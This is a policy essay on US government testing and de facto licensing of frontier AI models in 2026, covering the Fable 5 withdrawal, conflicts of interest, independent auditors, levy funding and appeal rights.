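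But someone who stands to gain from a rule can still be right to support it. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists wanted people to drink less, and the bootleggers wanted less competition. The bootleggers' motive did not affect whether the bans reduced drinking. Similarly, compulsory tests could both protect Anthropic's market position and prevent a catastrophe.

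A company's self-interest is a good reason to look closely at the details of a proposal it supports. A government worried about both danger and competition could test dangerous models from companies of any size and pay for small companies' tests. If a large company supported testing but opposed that subsidy, its interest in safety would look less sincere.

### A government that wants the models

Officials may judge a model leniently even if no company asks them to. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), promises to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research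 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own use for the hacking abilities it is supposed to assess.

These aims affect how dangerous a model has to be before an official will hold it back. An official who weighs costs and benefits would delay a release when:

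chance that delay prevents harm × size of harm > cost of delay

If a release could cause $100 billion in harm and delaying it would cost customers $2 billion, the official should delay it when the chance of harm is above 2%. Adding $8 billion for ground lost to China and for the government's own wait raises that threshold to 10%. A model with a 5% chance of causing the harm would then be released instead of delayed.

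Officials can reasonably consider those extra drawbacks of delay, because falling behind a hostile country could endanger people too. But the test is a formality if they weigh these drawbacks so heavily that no plausible result could delay a release, or if they promise a launch date and keep to it whatever the testers find. The FDA's experience with drug-review deadlines suggests that even a real review can become hasty as a promised date approaches.

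Being a customer can make the government stricter, since an army has good reason to reject a model that fails in combat. But a model that is reliable for soldiers can still help a terrorist. The government can also use its position as a buyer against a company. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after contract negotiations failed, and that Anthropic sued. Developers that saw this may hesitate to challenge the government's safety decisions.

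In the past, Congress has separated promoting an industry from regulating it. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created a separate regulator. In 1996 it removed promoting aviation from the FAA's mission. The FAA still relied too heavily on Boeing two decades later, so removing promotion from an agency's mission is not enough if the agency lacks the staff to check the industry's work itself. CAISI has both problems, since it is small and its focus areas include promoting the adoption of American AI.

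### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

As of October 2026, outsiders still couldn't tell which models the government's testing framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, raises these questions about what it calls a "de facto AI model licensing system".

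The June order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, and it asked agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued on June 8 that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability, a concern that events soon supported.

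| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them |
| June 26 | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
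| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 9 | OpenAI's date for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| August | The government reportedly finishes its testing framework and declines to publish it |

The government distrusted Anthropic before it withdrew Fable 5. White House officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review said that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the company's name.

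On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. They then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply with an order. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

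The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Taking part in government testing had therefore not protected Anthropic from having to withdraw the models suddenly.

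Anthropic later tested several older, weaker models and found they could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code to exploit a flaw, but every other model in the test could do this too. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers. The government didn't publish its own evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of a greater danger, acted out of distrust, or wanted to punish the company.

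The legal basis was unclear as well. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that certain exports need a license. The department often uses such letters to block sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one so broadly. The article adds that, without wider safety rules, the department may have had no other way to act.

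Anthropic regained its customers through private negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. These terms may improve safety, but other developers can't learn from them how to avoid the same treatment.

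OpenAI gave in to the government without a formal order. It had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6 but started with about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* reports that CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI set the public launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the limited one, according to Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). The reports of the approval don't mention any flaws found during those 13 days, so it is hard to know whether the delay made the model safer.

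*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that the White House announced in August that it would keep the framework secret, and that nothing requires the government to disclose how it assesses models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner at the Center for American Progress, warns that a president could secretly delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. The center is a liberal advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that another administration might also have had good reason to restrict Anthropic's models.

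"De facto licensing" fits what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because neither company felt able to release its model widely without the government's consent. It's less clear whether every later model has needed such consent, because the framework is secret.

### What unpredictability costs

The withdrawal immediately slowed some of Anthropic's customers. According to The Spokesman-Review, Michael Semick, who was using Fable 5 to build software for a marketing start-up in Seattle, said losing it would slow the business but not stop it.

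The fear of another withdrawal may do more harm than the 19 days without Fable 5. Suppose a company would earn an extra $200,000 a year by building its product on the best American model, but would have to spend $1.5 million on emergency changes if the government withdrew that model. The company should choose a weaker model if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above about 13% a year. This illustrates Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's wider finding that regulatory uncertainty discourages investment.

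Foreign customers have even more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them. French President Emmanuel Macron warned in June that American AI companies would suffer if their government could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The American government can't cut off a Chinese open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. In mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Price explains much of their popularity, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the withdrawal. But a policy that pushes customers toward models with weaker safeguards could reduce both safety and American sales.

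Unpredictability can also discourage people from reporting problems. In an open letter objecting to the withdrawal, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that security research should lead companies to improve their products, not be a reason to ban them. A researcher who finds a bug may not report it if they expect the report to shut down a useful model, and a company may tell the government less. The withdrawal also left defenders without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

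PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry began to miss the Biden administration's style of regulation. OpenAI said that government control over access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Companies dislike restrictions on their products, but a stricter rule published in advance might have disrupted them less than this nominally voluntary one.

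### Published results and separate funding

Publishing test results would let outsiders see whether the government treats similar models alike. If the government withdrew one model for a flaw that four others shared, the developer could cite the results as evidence of unequal treatment. The public could also question the approval of a model that the government's own testers thought dangerous. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help attackers, but the government could still publish the type of danger, its severity, and whether the developer fixed it. A short delay before publication would give the developer time to fix the flaw.

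Published results can't help much if there are too few testers to find problems. Goldman Sachs forecasts $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. A 0.01% levy on that spending would raise $140 million a year, 14 times CAISI's annual funding, although no single country could collect all of it. A fixed levy would also be safer than a fee for each test, since testers who depend on fees have a reason to please the companies they test.

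Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, proposes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that AI companies fund an independent nonprofit to pay evaluators. Nguyen notes that companies have often paid the evaluators who test their models and hired away the evaluators' staff with better pay. With the nonprofit in place, an evaluator's income would no longer depend directly on its verdict. The companies would still need to commit the money for several years, or they could threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome report.

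Neither arrangement protects testers from politicians. Money from a levy goes through the government, which could withhold it, and an official can order a well-funded agency not to publish. Testers need legal protection from such interference as well as a reliable income.

### Auditors the company does not choose

A company that picks its own auditor can avoid strict ones. The White House Accord lets each company pick its own, and Anthropic's $1 billion contract with Accenture shows how much an auditor could lose by displeasing a client.

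Good experimental evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

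The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. A second team can repeat a reading from a chimney, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree because they tried different attacks. Even so, an AI regulator could copy the experiment's main features by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning them at random, and having a second team repeat some of their tests.

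In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that society needs outside oversight to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Even a well-meaning company may neglect harm to outsiders, because it suffers little of that harm itself.

Nguyen proposes that Congress authorize a self-regulatory organisation overseen by the Commerce Department. The organisation could fund and certify evaluators, write rules, respond to incidents and enforce standards. Unlike the self-regulation Wheeler criticizes, it would be backed by law and have a public supervisor. American stockbrokers already work under a similar body, which can fine or expel them. Industry experts could contribute without enforcement depending on each company's goodwill.

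The largest companies could dominate the organisation and write rules that suit them. Congress could reduce this risk by giving most seats on the organisation's board to people with no financial ties to AI companies. The supervising department would also need enough staff to recognise a weak rule, a requirement the FAA failed to meet when overseeing Boeing.

### Narrow powers and the right to appeal

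A government that can withdraw any model for any reason may use that power to punish critics. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI assess models but have no power to restrict them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI. Congress would receive that finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence.

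The expiry date would not have helped Fable 5, which returned after 19 days. The written finding might have helped, because CAISI would have had to explain why the flaw justified withdrawing the whole model. But the proposal would also require evidence of "broad, ongoing harm". That standard is too strict for the worst dangers, since a government should be able to stop a model that could help someone start a pandemic before anyone uses it for that. Clear evidence of severe and imminent danger would be a better requirement.

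Public criteria would also help a company tell a repairable bug from an emergency. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating methods that bypass safeguards. It rates how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. The scale is a sensible starting point, but a government body should set the level at which it will act, because Boeing's assessment of MCAS shows the risk of letting a company judge the severity of its own failures.

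A right to appeal would let a company challenge a decision that ignored these criteria. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review and a possible vote in Congress to overturn a restriction. The process would have to be fast, because a company facing a six-month wait would probably accept almost any private settlement to get its model back online sooner. A judge with security clearance could examine secret evidence and hold a first hearing within days. The model would stay offline in the meantime if the danger appeared severe.

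Appeals mainly protect companies from officials who are too strict. A company can go to court when the government blocks its model, but the people a wrongly approved model might harm usually don't know they are at risk. If only companies can appeal, officials may avoid trouble by approving doubtful models. Testers therefore need a way to object, such as a right to report their concerns to Congress or an inspector general when their managers overrule them.
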